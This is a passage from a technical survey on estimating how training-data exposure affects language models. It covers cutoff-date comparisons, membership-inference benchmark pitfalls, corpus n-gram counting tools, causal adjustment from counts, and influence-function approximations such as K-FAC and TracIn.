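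A second model with a different cutoff helps to judge how much of GPT-4's decline came from later problems being harder. Huang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder, an open model that probably saw problems from as late as early 2023. Between the 21 months before GPT-4's cutoff and the two years after it, GPT-4's success rate on easy problems fell from 73.2% to 11.5%, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 22.7% to 12.5%. If DeepSeek-Coder's whole decline was due to harder problems, and these reduced every model's success rate by the same proportion, GPT-4 would still have solved about 40% of the later easy problems. Rising difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's decline.

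### Dated benchmarks since then

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records the contest date of every problem, so evaluators can test a model only on problems from after its training cutoff or check whether its success rate drops at that date. Zhang and Stadie looked for such a drop in published results on 1,055 problems. They compared the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of models whose cutoffs were in 2025. The newer models could have seen problems from both before and after the older models' cutoffs, so changes in their success rates should mostly reflect changes in problem difficulty.

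GPT-4o's relative success rate was 9.0 points lower in the 160 days after its October 2023 cutoff than in the 160 days before it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was in April 2024, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a statistically significant drop at any of the other five dates tested, although one estimate was very imprecise. Two drops at different cutoffs are better evidence of a training data effect than a single drop, because a batch of harder problems would have affected both models at the same time.

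The drop in performance after a training cutoff depends on how the benchmark words its questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions applied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop after their cutoffs on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with scientific papers. Three models that filled in blanks in the papers' abstracts scored 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower on papers from after their training cutoffs. Eight models answered multi-step questions that another model had written from papers in the same collection, and scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the later papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier.

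A model whose performance doesn't drop at its cutoff may still have trained on the source material. The Hubble experiments support this, since memorising a benchmark question did little to help models answer other questions from the same benchmark. A cutoff test that uses only one wording may therefore miss an effect that another wording would reveal.

### Better on recent events without having seen the answers

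Models can also do worse on later material without having seen any of the earlier test items. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses medical cases with known dates, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoffs than on the full set. Some models may have trained on the earlier cases, but medical knowledge also goes out of date, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

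Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem by testing five leading models on questions whose answers they could not have seen. The questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and all were settled at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half. A standard contamination check would have wrongly flagged all four.

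The likely reason is what Zhang and Stadie call recency. A model's training data covers more of the background to an election held two months after its cutoff than to one held a year after. Recency also has an effect before the cutoff, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison combines the effects of recency and exposure.

More questions would not solve this. Let $m$ be the observed error on questions settled before the cutoff, $m_0$ the error the model would have made without exposure to the answers, and $L$ the reduction due to exposure. Then

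$$m = m_0 - L$$

and the data show only $m$. If the observed error is 0.10 before the cutoff and 0.16 after it, exposure may have reduced the error by 0.06. Or $m_0$ may also have been 0.10, in which case exposure did nothing. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish such cases, however many there are. Researchers have to add an assumption, such as a smooth trend at the cutoff, or a comparison model that was not exposed.

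To test whether the drop in score at a training cutoff measures exposure correctly, the researchers trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on nearly identical sets of 95 million tokens. The first copy's data included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions settled before an artificial cutoff. The second copy's data included the same documents with the outcomes removed. The score was how much lower the model's squared error was than that of a human forecast. At the artificial cutoff, it fell by 0.052 in the first copy and by 0.012 in the second, so the method detected the planted answers, and recency alone produced little of the drop.

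Yet the jump was about twice the average benefit of having seen the answers, which was 0.024 when the researchers compared the two copies on the same questions. Part of the excess arose because the answer to 83% of the questions in the documents was "no", which taught the first copy to favour "no" in general. This did little harm to its forecasts on the earlier questions but worsened those on the later ones. A jump at the cutoff can therefore include worse performance on new questions as well as better performance on old ones.

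Zhang and Stadie compared four commercial and open models with models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. These comparisons could have missed jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. One of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a jump of 0.078 when they compared it with archived forecasts that related models had made before the answers were known. That estimate is based on 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other.

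### Uncertain dates

All of this assumes that the developer's stated cutoff is accurate. Developers usually state only the month, and sometimes only the year. In another test, Zhang and Stadie had to assume a boundary of July 2025 for a Qwen model whose cutoff was given as 2026. The model may have trained on text from both sides of that boundary, so the test could not detect exposure that helped the model equally on both sides.

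*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that even a correct cutoff date doesn't show what is in the training data. In its test, GPT-4.1 predicted research topics successfully 74.4% of the time for periods before its stated training cutoff and 72.8% for later ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.3 to +8.5). The periods also differed in how many papers they contained, so even a precise estimate of the difference would not have measured contamination.

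Post-training can add text from after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of later data. They suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo was trained on more such data, which could explain why its success on later Codeforces problems still had a slight, statistically uncertain relationship with the problems' presence on GitHub.

New pages also contain old text. An article from 2024 may quote a speech from 2019 at length, and a new contest problem may reuse an old idea with different names. A model may therefore have learned much of the supposedly unseen material from earlier copies. Like later data in post-training, this makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide any effect of exposure. Researchers can search the training data for earlier copies when the data are public, but for most commercial models they can only search the web.

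### When the cutoff comes with a different model

Many behaviours can't be tested with dated questions. In the invented case of the shutdown stories, the test scenario has no publication date to compare with a model's cutoff. Researchers can only compare models with cutoffs before and after the wave of stories, which brings back the problems of selection and maturation.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used benchmark scores from 12 models, but for most benchmarks every model had a training cutoff after the release date, so there was no unexposed model to compare with. The paper obtained a stable estimate only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

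Newer models may also score higher on a benchmark because they were trained on the kind of task it tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that newer models outperformed older ones trained with similar computing power on MMLU and a school mathematics benchmark. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each task. The older models caught up by training on other questions, so memorised test questions are unlikely to have been the main cause of the gap. Someone who compared the models only by cutoff date could have mistaken the effect of training on similar tasks for exposure to the benchmark itself.

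One way to separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the model is to use models whose cutoffs fall within the period under study. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, did this with earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions about recent results. Seven models from different developers scored the transcripts of 1,946 calls from 2024 on 13 measures, such as sentiment and how clearly managers answered. The models often disagreed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between pairs. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked whether different cutoffs explained the disagreement, since a model trained on later news might have learned how the share price reacted to a call, which could affect its score.

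Four of the models had cutoffs in 2023, so their training data could not have included news about any of the calls. Google's model had a cutoff in early 2025, so its data could have included news about all of them. Only two models had cutoffs partway through the year of the calls. DeepSeek's was in July 2024, with 1,242 calls before it and 704 after. The cutoff for Alibaba's Qwen was in June, with 970 calls before it and 976 after.

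For each call, the researchers measured how far a model's score was from the average of the other models. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in DeepSeek and Qwen at their cutoffs with the change in the other five models over the same months.

DeepSeek's deviation rose by 0.020 after its cutoff, which was statistically significant but small next to its average deviation of 0.46. Qwen's changed by −0.005, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek's increase came mainly from scores for corporate culture, quality and clarity, which have no later outcome for a model to have memorised. Its sentiment scores, where memorised market reactions should matter most, barely changed.

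Boustanifar and Mansouri also tested directly whether the models used remembered share prices. If a model had, its sentiment scores should match the market reaction better for calls before its cutoff. The correlation between DeepSeek's scores and the share-price reaction instead rose from 0.17 before the cutoff to 0.27 after it, the same rise as for the five comparison models. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.18, while the comparison models' rose from 0.20 to 0.22 over the same period.

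Comparisons between models supported the same conclusion. Pairs with cutoffs further apart did not agree less. The OpenAI and Mistral models both had cutoffs in October 2023, but they agreed with each other no more than they did with Google's model, whose cutoff was 15 months later.

This is a good way to separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the model, but it relies on only two models, which crossed their cutoffs about a month apart. Even with thousands of scores, DeepSeek may have responded differently to something else that changed in the second half of 2024. The prompts also told the models to judge only the supplied text, which leaves less room for outside knowledge than a forecast does. Boustanifar and Mansouri's result is therefore limited to little evidence that cutoffs explain why models disagree when scoring a given text, and it doesn't contradict the drops on programming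 problems.

### Membership benchmarks split by date

Cutoff dates also seem to make it easy to build benchmarks for membership inference. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treated old Wikipedia pages about events as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. Several other benchmarks split books and scientific papers in a similar way.

Such a split is much cruder than a regression discontinuity, because years can separate the two groups. A page about a 2023 event is likely to mention 2023, so a program can classify it correctly by looking for the year. Das and others beat the published attacks with classifiers that either looked for dates in this way or learned which words were typical of each group. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024), likewise separated members from non-members with a classifier based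 only on which words a text contained.

These results show that a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that an attack detected training data, because one can get the same score without the model. They don't prove that the attacks detected only dates. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and others tested the attacks on Pythia models, where random splits of the Pile provide members and non-members of the same age. Most attacks did little better than guessing. Zhang and Stadie cite this work as evidence that the earlier successes came from the difference in age.

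The same weakness affects newer detectors whose developers check them against cutoff dates. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a contamination score and applies it to benchmarks with yearly editions. In six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after the cutoff. A score that responded only to the age of the questions could produce the same pattern. Training a classifier on the questions alone would show how easy the editions are to tell apart, and random insertion would avoid the problem.

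## Counting how often a text or fact appears in the corpus

When a model's training data are public, researchers can look up the texts instead of relying on dates. They count how often a fact, phrase or sentence occurs in the corpus and check whether the model handles common ones differently from rare ones. They use the count to estimate how much the model was exposed to each one in training. This takes little compute because it requires neither a new training run nor a series of checkpoints. But the counts are not randomly assigned, so selection and correlated content can both distort the comparison.

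### What an exact count includes

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "aabaca", the sorted texts are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". To count the letter "a", the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it. Every entry between them also begins with "a", so the count is four. Each step of the search can halve the remaining range, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

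The engine counts only exact matches, so small differences in wording can change the count a lot. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, found 838 instances of "olympics gold medalist" in a large web corpus, but 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist". Their tool also finds phrases with similar words. When they searched the corpus for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338. The softer search flagged another 36, of which 29 were genuine matches, including mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers.

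Neither kind of search finds a text that expresses the same content in entirely different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded benchmark tasks. They used numerical representations of meaning to find candidates and had a language model judge them. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they found.

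Such paraphrases can change a model's behaviour, though a count of exact matches would not include them. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 examples in 10,000 were paraphrases of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The models then scored 10 to 11 points higher even on MuSR questions that the researchers had not paraphrased.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes further pitfalls. A curly quotation mark or a different line break is enough to prevent a match, and a 140-word paragraph typically has a count of zero even if the corpus contains many copies of the book it comes from. The public index for OLMo 2 leaves out mid-training data. A server that is down can also return zero, so Nik Khah began each batch of queries with a phrase certain to be in the corpus.

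### Counting facts by the names in them

The same fact can be worded in many ways, so Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its corpus contained around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000.

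The count only roughly measures exposure to the fact. The team read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues argue against this by showing that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy shows that the answers are easy to find in a text, not that they are easy to learn.

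The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is better evidence of causation, but the removal cut both the corpus and the length of training by about 30%. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had removed, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from the model being worse in general. Accuracy also could not fall far on questions with few documents, because the first model rarely answered them correctly. When Nadkarni and colleagues later replaced documents that mentioned both names, without shortening training, much of the knowledge remained.

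Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents for the same questions in five corpora collected in different ways, and the rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from a corpus that a model never trained on would therefore probably predict the model's accuracy almost as well as counts from its own training corpus. A correlation between count and accuracy cannot, on its own, show that the model learned the fact from the documents counted.

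The correlation also appears in newer models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references in 16 models, and a curve based on model size and topic frequency explained about 60% of the variation. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact, models are more likely to stick to the fact if its subject is common in the training data. The strength of this effect varied between models.

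### Estimating a causal effect from counts

The simplest way to deal with a suspected confounder is to include it in the same regression as the count, though it is hard to know which variables to include. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) does this for the frequency and predictability of phrases, which had a correlation of 0.34 in its test of Olmo 3 7B.

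Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, chose theirs by drawing a graph of which variables they assumed to affect which others. They studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. If such a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in ...", it might answer "Chicago" simply because the two names often appear together. The graph shows which variables $Z$ the researchers must hold constant to estimate the effect of a property of the data, $X$, on the model's answer, $Y$:

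$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\,P(Z = z)$$

Here $do(X)$ means setting $X$ to some value, as in an experiment, instead of only observing it. The formula compares cases within groups that have the same $Z$, then averages the results, weighting each group by its size.

Elazar and colleagues estimated three effects. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model gave the answer that each property of the data favoured. BERT-base is the smaller of the two original BERT models, and RoBERTa is a related model that the team retrained on BERT's data.

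| Property of the data | Held constant | BERT-base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence appears in the corpus | Phrase, fact, and how often the two names appear together | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| The answer is the one that appears most often with the phrase | Whether the exact sentence appears | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| The answer is the name that appears most often with the subject | How often the two names appear together, in five ranges | 18.5 | 5.8 |

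For the last of these, the researchers compared the word that appeared most often alongside the subject with the next most frequent one. They included sentences that call for a different answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of ...", to test whether the models ignored the wording. The effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 versions of BERT with different seeds, so it did not depend on a single run. It was close to zero in models with random parameters.

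The method can adjust only for variables in the graph. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates rest on "a strong and untestable assumption" that nothing unobserved affects both the data and the answer. Some of the adjustment is also coarse because it groups counts into ranges. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but both pairs fall in the top range, which covers all counts above 1,000.

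Names also appear together partly because facts connect them. In the example above, a model would answer "France" if it had learned that Paris is the capital of France but ignored the word "not", or if it had learned only that the two names often appear together. The estimate does not distinguish between these explanations.

### The same sentence in two corpora

Nik Khah varied the count without changing the sentence by comparing OLMo 2 and Pythia, which trained on public corpora containing different numbers of copies of the same books. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appears about 100 times in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and about 10 times in the Pile, Pythia's corpus. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, the figures are 5 and 14. If more copies help a model predict a sentence, OLMo 2 should have an advantage over Pythia on the *Moby Dick* sentence but not on one from Sherlock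 Holmes.

For a sentence $x$, let $L(x)$ be a model's loss, which is the negative of the log-likelihood per token, and let $c(x)$ be the number of copies in the model's corpus. The design compares two differences:

$$\Delta L(x) = L_{\text{OLMo}}(x) - L_{\text{Pythia}}(x)$$

$$\Delta C(x) = \ln(1 + c_{\text{OLMo}}(x)) - \ln(1 + c_{\text{Pile}}(x))$$

$\Delta C$ is about 2.2 for the sentence from *Moby Dick* and −0.9 for the one from Sherlock Holmes. If exposure matters, $\Delta L$ should be negatively correlated with $\Delta C$. The effects of a sentence's length, topic and style cancel out if they are the same for both models.

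The sample consisted of 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels. The rank correlation between their counts in the two corpora was only 0.15, far below the correlations that Kandpal and colleagues found for facts, so there was plenty of variation between the corpora to analyse.

Nik Khah compared each sentence only with others from the same book. The rank correlation between $\Delta L$ and $\Delta C$ was −0.084 (p = 0.016) for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 (p = 0.067) for those with about 13 billion. Both correlations have the expected sign, but the difference in copies accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

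When Nik Khah instead reduced each book to its median values and compared the six books, the correlations were −0.94 for the smaller models and −0.49 for the larger ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the first figure, because only 6 of the 720 possible orderings of six books would give a correlation at least that negative. But books differ in much more than their number of copies. Suppose OLMo 2's corpus contains more nineteenth-century prose, which makes all of Melville easier for it to predict. If *Moby Dick* also has relatively many copies in that corpus, the comparison will attribute to those copies an advantage that comes from other books.

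Nik Khah tried to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing models of different sizes, since larger models usually memorise more. On the 585 sentences available, the correlation between books was weaker for the larger models, which counts against memorisation. But the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.63 to +0.74, so the test provides very little evidence either way.

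Dozens of copies may have a noticeable effect even though the correlation within books is weak. Relative counts varied mostly between books, so comparing sentences within a book discards much of the variation in the number of copies. Both measures are also noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The counts miss reformatted copies, and the loss on a sentence of 10 to 16 words is imprecise. In the largest Hubble model, by contrast, the randomly inserted biographies had a clear effect after 16 copies.

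### Why famous sentences don't settle the question

A model's loss seems to show much more clearly that a sentence was in the corpus when the sentence has a thousand or more copies there. Nik Khah tested whether the loss of OLMo 2 1B could distinguish sentences in the corpus from sentences absent from it, most of which were corpus sentences with one word changed. For ordinary sentences from the novels, the AUC was 0.60 and did not rise with the number of copies between 1 and 999. For twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels and a line from *Hamlet*, the AUC was 0.83 (interval 0.65 to 0.98). These lines had a median of 1,192 copies.

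At this level, though, the two corpora no longer contrast usefully, because all twelve lines were more common in OLMo 2's corpus by fairly similar factors. The ratio between the two counts varied about sixfold across most of the famous lines, compared with 27-fold across most of the ordinary sentences. To separate copying from fame, researchers would need lines that are famous in one corpus and rare in the other, and Nik Khah knows of no public pair of corpora that has them.

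People misquote famous lines, parody them and discuss them in essays. A count of exact matches excludes these texts, but a model could learn to predict a famous line partly from them.

### Why changing one word is not a fair control

A copy with one word changed looks like an ideal control because it has the same author, topic and length, and almost the same wording. Nik Khah replaced one word with a near-synonym in 92 sentences and checked that the new versions did not appear in the corpus. The models predicted the original better in at least 92% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token, which makes each token of the original about 1.5 times as probable on average.

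If memory caused this gap, the gap should be larger for sentences with more copies. In the two smaller models, it was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. In the 13-billion-parameter model it rose somewhat, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the gap probably arises because the author's word fits better. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model that had never seen her sentence would probably still prefer it to "rather a week". A test that compared each sentence with its altered copy would therefore seem to detect training data very accurately when it was mostly detecting good word choice. Random insertion avoids this problem because both texts in a pair are natural.

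Other controls can make the result look better. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with newly written modern sentences instead of altered copies, the AUC in the smallest model rose from 0.83 to 0.94. The intervals overlap, but one would expect a rise when the controls differ more in style, as they do in benchmarks split by date.

The gap between the famous lines and their altered copies grew with model size, which does suggest memory. It was 0.55 nats per token in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.79 in the 7-billion and 0.93 in the 13-billion. The lines were equally famous in all three cases, so fame alone does not explain the growth. But a larger model may also learn more from the discussion around a famous line.

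These results all come from a single-author preprint covering six novels and twelve famous lines. The largest models also ran at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise and could have hidden a stronger effect. The result within books suggests that natural counts are weak evidence, but it is not a precise estimate of the effect of a copy.

### From matching text to a cause

Users of OLMo models can search for training text that matches an answer themselves. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from AI2 that does this in an average of about 4.5 seconds per answer. It covers 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and works as follows:

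1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, given how common their individual tokens are.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many keywords they share with the question and answer, using BM25.

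In one example, a model solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. Many matches are less informative. A language model rating relevance from 0 to 3 gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) also found exact matching ineffective for code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed.

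OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer. One reason is that text no model wrote also has matches. The infini-gram paper reports a search of the Pile for human-written text, after filtering out training documents that overlapped heavily with it. For each token in the text, the six tokens before it typically appeared together somewhere in the corpus. Longer and rarer matches are less likely to be coincidences, but many documents can still contain the same phrase, and the model may have learned it from any one of them or from all of them together. A matching phrase is also little evidence of where the rest of the answer came from.

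A model can sometimes complete a text word for word without an exact copy in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences from the training data whose second half a model could produce when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word. Some of these had near-duplicates in the corpus or shared shorter passages with other documents, and some were simple patterns such as counting. When a broader filter also removed partial matches, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the sequences. A matching tool would have found an exact copy of every sequence in the original corpus, but the model needed those copies for at most about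 60% of them.

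## Estimating influence from gradients instead of retraining

Retraining a model without a document can show what that document did, but nobody can afford to repeat this for every document in a corpus. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, or about half a billion documents if each has a thousand tokens. At their price of $35,000 per model, retraining once for each document would cost about $17.5 trillion. The effect of one document could also easily be too small to distinguish from the differences between repeated runs.

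Gradient-based methods take an existing model and calculate how its behaviour would change if one training text counted slightly more or less. They require the model's parameters and its training data.

### The influence function, step by step

The oldest of these methods, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives it in a way that also shows where it fails.

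Suppose there are $N$ training texts, and $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on text $i$ when the model has parameters $w$. Let $J(w)$ be the average loss over all texts, and $w^*$ the parameters that minimize it. Adding $\frac{\epsilon}{N}\ell_m(w)$ to $J(w)$ changes the weight of text $m$, and setting $\epsilon = -1$ removes the text.

1. At the best parameters the gradient is zero, since otherwise another step would lower the loss further. So $\nabla J(w^*) = 0$ before the change, and $\nabla J(w) + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla \ell_m(w) = 0$ after it.
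2. If $\epsilon$ is small, the new best parameters are close to the old ones, at $w^* + \Delta$. The gradient of $J$ there is roughly $H\Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes in each direction, or how curved the loss is.
3. Therefore $H\Delta + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\nabla \ell_m(w^*) \approx 0$, which gives $\Delta \approx -\frac{\epsilon}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_m(w^*)$.
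4. Set $\epsilon = -1$ to remove the text, and multiply by the gradient of the behaviour $f$, which says how much the behaviour changes as the parameters move.

The result is

$$f(\text{without}) - f(\text{with}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(w^*)$$

The effect of the text, as defined at the start, is the same number with the opposite sign.

A simple example has one parameter, $w$, and four "texts", the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$, the average loss is lowest when $w$ is the mean, 4. The behaviour is $w$ itself, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The influence function therefore estimates that removing 10 changes $w$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

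The estimate falls short because it follows a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$, while the true relationship is a curve. If the number 10 has a weight of $1 + \epsilon$, the mean is

$$\frac{16 + 10\epsilon}{4 + \epsilon}$$

The slope of this curve is 1.5 at $\epsilon = 0$ but about 2.7 at $\epsilon = -1$. As the weight on the number 10 falls, the total weight falls too, so each further reduction moves the mean more.

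When one number is removed from a mean of $N$ numbers, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, which is 4/3 here. With half a billion documents, the difference would be negligible for any one document, but not for a large group. If a tenth of the numbers are removed, the true change is 11% larger than the sum of the individual estimates.

A more serious problem for language models is that the derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training found it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, add that the Hessian of such a network generally has no inverse, because the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. In practice, researchers use the final parameters anyway and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction so that an inverse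 exists.

### What the approximations give up

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. The simplest solution is to drop the Hessian, leaving the dot product of two gradients, one for the behaviour and one for the training text. This gradient similarity estimates how much one more training step on the text would change the model's current behaviour, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing the text from the training data.

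Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss over the corpus is 100 times as curved along the first as along the second. The gradient is (1, 1) for the behaviour, (10, 0) for text A and (0, 1) for text B. Plain similarity, the dot product with the behaviour's gradient, gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Dividing each component by its curvature changes the scores to 0.1 for A and 1 for B, which reverses their order. The other texts already determine the first parameter closely, so removing A would hardly move it.

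Plain similarity also overrates unusual texts with very large gradients, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out. Dividing each gradient by its length prevents this, but also discards real differences in how strongly texts change the model.

TrackStar, a method that Chang and others published in 2025 for pretraining data, keeps some information about curvature by shrinking the gradients first. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving dot products. An approximate Hessian for these short lists is small enough to invert. According to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), most modern methods rely on some such approximation because inverting the full matrix would take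 too much memory and computing time. Random projection adds noise to every score, and shorter lists add more.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the full gradients and simplifies the Hessian. It treats each layer separately. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, and the gradient for those weights is the product of the inputs and the gradient at the layer's output. If these two vary independently, two small matrices can describe the layer's curvature, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its part of the Hessian would have 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total.

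The independence assumption is often wrong. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. Grosse and others used it in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models. Both versions ignore curvature that involves more than one layer. Bae and colleagues note that EK-FAC also replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. This keeps the calculation stable but is another departure from the formula.

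Model size is now less of an obstacle than the size of the corpus. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that ran plain similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four processors. The software saves work by storing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and calculating exact dot products from them, without building the full gradient. But each test run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. The training data for the K2 Team's model is more than 50 million times as long.

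Some researchers save computation by using only the last layer's gradients. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this is a poor choice. In a small text classifier, the gradients of two random examples had an average similarity of 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first. When gradients are that similar, many examples get large scores that cancel each other out, which makes it hard to tell from the scores which example mattered. Using only the first layer worked better in their retraining tests. They studied classifiers, so the result may not carry over to models that write text.

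Berdoz and colleagues avoid calculating a gradient for every training text. They take a text that the model wrote and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the text more probable, and the other for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less probable. They then compare each training text's loss under the two copies and rank the texts by the size of the difference.

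The influence formula partly supports this reversal, because swapping the two gradients leaves the result unchanged if the behaviour is the loss on a text. But the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so a highly ranked text may have made the output less likely. The method also has to run the model on the whole corpus again for each output, and Berdoz and colleagues used corpora of at most 230 million tokens.

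### Following the training path

The standard formula computes both gradients at the final model, so two identical copies of a text get the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. But the experiments with inserted documents show that the effects of an early and a late exposure can develop very differently.

In the example of the four numbers, the effect of removing 10 depends on when it appears in training. Suppose that $w$ starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the next number. If 10 comes first, $w$ goes from 0 to 5, 3, 2.5 and finally 2.75. Without the step on 10, $w$ would end at 2.125, so removing 10 changes the result by −0.625. If 10 comes last, the final step moves $w$ from 2.125 to 6.06, so removing 10 changes the result by −3.94. The influence function's estimate is −1.5 for both orders, and it applies to a run that ended at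 the mean.

**TracIn** adds up what happened each time the training program used a text. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the ideal score as the total fall in the loss on a test example over all the steps that used the training text in question. Recording this would mean testing the model at every step, so the practical version uses gradients at a few saved checkpoints:

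$$\text{TracIn}(m, q) = \sum_c \eta_c\,\nabla \ell_m(w_c) \cdot \nabla \ell_q(w_c)$$

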